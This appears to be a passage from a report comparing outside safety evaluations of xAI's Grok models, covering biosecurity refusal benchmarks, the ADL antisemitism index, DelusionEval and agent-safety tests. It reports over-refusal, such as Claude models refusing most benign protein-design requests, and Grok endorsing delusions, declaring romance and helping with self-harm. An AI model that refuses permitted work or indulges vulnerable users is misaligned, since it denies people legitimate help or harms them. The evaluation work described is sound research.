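| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Refuses half of all tasks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Highest refusal rates in July | 62% | 26% | 37% | 44% |
| Grok 4.6 in September | 59.2% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 62.0% |

A model that refuses everything would score 50% under a simple average, higher than a model with July's highest refusal rates, but zero under the harmonic mean. LatchBio's own post instead calls the score a "weighted sum", which could reward indiscriminate refusal as a simple average would. The choice of formula barely affects Grok 4.6's score because its two rates are close together.

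The score of 62% is clearly better than the 50% a model could get by refusing half of all tasks at random, but Grok 4.6 still missed about two in five hidden hazards and failed to complete more than a third of the routine tasks. xAI's statement that the model refuses hazards "while not diminishing performance on routine biological work" is therefore too generous, at least for routine work that involves pathogens and toxins. In July, at least one configuration had refused only 7% of the same routine tasks.

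There were only 46 hidden hazards, so a different set of equally difficult tasks could easily have changed the 59.2% result by 10 percentage points or more. But chance can't plausibly explain the whole increase from around 13%.

LatchBio's account of how Grok reached its decisions is encouraging. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter. Grok declined one task because the user's cover story didn't match the attached file. Its responses also depended on a task's purpose: it helped to neutralise toxins but refused to redesign them. A model that makes these distinctions itself depends less on filters, which xAI uses only in some of its products.

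LatchBio had tested earlier checkpoints, or saved versions, of Grok 4.6 and called the new one a significant improvement. Neither company explained in its post what xAI changed between checkpoints. A customer who used "Grok 4.6" in mid-August and again in September could therefore have got noticeably different safeguards. A benchmark score for a hosted model needs a date or checkpoint number as well as the model's name.

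### Why 59% and 100% can both be true

xAI's own model card for Grok 4.6 reports that the system refused 100% of restricted biological requests. That test measures whether Grok declines to answer a question on a forbidden subject. The LatchBio test also measures whether Grok can work out that the subject is forbidden, since the request itself gives little sign of it. A model that fails to recognise a toxin from its sequence will help to produce it, however firmly its developer has trained it to refuse.

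xAI and LatchBio may also have tested different checkpoints. The model card appeared on release day, and LatchBio's good result came from a later version. If the 100% came from one of the earlier checkpoints, the same model scored considerably below 59% on LatchBio's test.

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Grok 4 reportedly identified nerve agents as dangerous and then explained them, and more refusal training could correct that. A model that overlooks a hidden hazard needs to understand biology better, which would also make it more useful to an attacker if its refusals failed.

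### LatchBio's connection with xAI

xAI calls LatchBio's analysis "independent". The two companies published on the same day and linked their announcements, so they must have coordinated to some extent. xAI also mentions LatchBio as an example of the outside evaluators whose work complements its own tests.

LatchBio has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers. It offers them benchmarks, audits and adversarial testing, according to its services page, *Latch Biosecurity*. Its job advertisement, *Research Partnerships Lead*, mentions work with "many frontier labs" but doesn't name them. There is no public evidence that xAI is a customer or paid for the retest, and neither announcement includes a funding statement.

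There are some reasons to trust the result anyway. LatchBio and its partners designed the benchmark before Grok 4.6 came out, and their July results were unflattering to Grok. They also keep nearly all of the tasks private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers but also harder for other researchers to repeat the test. LatchBio could settle most doubts by stating who paid, whether xAI could have stopped publication, and whether xAI saw the earlier scores before it produced the new checkpoint.

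### What over-refusal costs

The clearest measurements of over-refusal come from the benign requests in RefusalBench, which concern human proteins with no biosecurity warnings attached. The four Claude models refused 43.8% of them on average, compared with 12.9% for all the other models. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused all the dual-use requests, so the increase brought no improvement there. Of 23 requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign.

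The Claude models hinder some researchers more than others, refusing 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Almost all their refusals had the same stated reason, which suggests a standard filter rather than a judgment about each case. The figures therefore show what Anthropic's customers would experience, but not necessarily how Anthropic trained the models.

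Over-refusal does more harm when a model works through a project by itself. If a project has five steps and the model refuses each one independently, a refusal rate of 3.0% lets about 86% of projects finish. At 33.3% about 13% finish, and at 76.6% fewer than 1 in 1,000 do. In practice, a model that accepts one step is probably more likely to accept the next, so more projects would finish. Weidener and colleagues cite a trial in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task they were given.

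The people who built the two benchmarks have an interest in the results. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who worked on BioSecBench-Refusal, described his experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Weidener and colleagues work for a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence and had run into flat refusals on tasks they considered routine. Their counts may still be right, but a team from a biosecurity agency might have drawn the line between benign and dual-use work differently.

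Neither benchmark measures the harm refusals cause. A blocked researcher may lose an afternoon, switch to another chatbot or apply for one of the less restricted models that Anthropic offers to verified organisations. Being able to switch makes over-refusal less harmful, but it also makes justified refusals less effective, because malicious users can switch too.

A developer can stop obvious misuse without refusing many benign requests. The website for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* lists nine models that refuse nearly all openly dangerous requests. Their refusal rates on benign requests range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. On this evidence, xAI has a good case for fewer unnecessary refusals. Grok 4.20, the model that best supports that case, had received far more refusal training than Grok 4.

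### Antisemitic and extremist prompts

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, released a comparison of six chatbots on 28 January 2026. The ADL held more than 25,000 chats with them, using prompts that covered antisemitic, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas, and had people and AI models grade the replies.

Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reported that Grok came last in the ADL's index on countering antisemitism, with 21 points out of 100, and Claude came first with 80. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives scores of 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini and 31 for Llama.

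Grok's performance depended on the type of prompt. It often identified bias when asked survey-style questions but scored zero on some other parts of the test, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*. The researchers also used longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. A chatbot may recognise an antisemitic claim when asked about it directly but still repeat it in a summary.

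To score well on the index, a chatbot has to recognise hateful ideas and argue against them. Unlike in the biology tests, it doesn't have to refuse, so a chatbot that answers every question could in principle come first. The ADL had to decide which criticisms of Israel and Zionism a chatbot should counter, and some people would reject its choices. The overall score combines this disputed category with the less controversial ones. The chatbots typically did better with old antisemitic myths, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than with the other two categories.

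The ADL ran its tests between August and October 2025, soon after Grok's posts praising Hitler. xAI had already withdrawn the prompt lines it blamed for those posts, but Grok still finished well behind most of its competitors. This suggests that the model or its remaining instructions contributed to the problem. The index predates all Grok models released in 2026.

### Conversations with delusional users

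Common Sense Media had tested how Grok answers teenagers in distress, but it had not measured how often Grok fails or how its rivals handle the same conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured both for a related problem in *DelusionEval*. They collected conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. They selected 589 extracts in which the chatbot had behaved badly, then had each of several newer models write the next reply.

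A grading model checked these replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings for the user. The team tested the version of Grok 4.20 that answers without reasoning first.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Relationship behaviour | Help with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | About 70% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
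| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

Grok had the worst result of all the tested models in each of these three categories. Its rates were lower than those in the original conversations, but that is a very easy standard because the researchers had picked those extracts for their harmful replies. Even GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original harm, did much better when they ran it again. Grok did worse than GPT-4o did in that second run, which is a fairer comparison.

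Refusals account for very little of the difference between models. Only 5.4% of all replies were refusals, and most of the rest were ordinary conversation. A user who believes that a chatbot has become conscious hasn't asked for anything forbidden, so a refusal policy about weapons and crime doesn't apply. The developer has to train the model to disagree kindly and to stop playing along. This may be why Grok 4.20 did so well with dangerous biology and so badly on this test. xAI has also sold companions, such as Ani, that act as the user's lover, but the test didn't use their system prompts, so those prompts can't explain the relationship result.

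Moore and colleagues list several limitations. Eighteen people can't represent all vulnerable users, and the earlier messages came from another company's chatbot, which may have led Grok to give replies it would not have given otherwise. The grading model agreed with human judgments 78% of the time. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, and an OpenAI model did the grading, although the low marks for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro make deliberate favouritism unlikely.

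The extracts were also short, at around 19 messages. In tests with longer histories, mostly on GPT-5.4, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This supports the idea that chatbots' behavior drifts as a conversation grows, which is one possible reason the children's companion turned explicit. Grok may therefore behave worse after weeks of conversation than it did in these short extracts. The results may also be out of date, because xAI reports that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 did well on its own self-harm test. Nobody seems to have published DelusionEval results for either model.

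### Agents and deliberate attacks

Outside results are scarcest for Grok as an agent. No outside group seems to have published AgentHarm scores for it, so the 30% compliance rate that xAI reported for Grok 4.20 has no independent check. An outside run could also show more than a compliance rate does. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm scores how fully an agent carries out a malicious task, from 0 to 1, and measures refusal separately. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but fails at it would get a low harm score without having refused. A drop in Grok's harm score could therefore mean that it has become better at refusing or only worse at carrying out the tasks.

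The biology and delusion tests also didn't involve people systematically trying to break the safeguards. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Grok 4.5's safeguards were the cheapest to defeat among the four models it tested.
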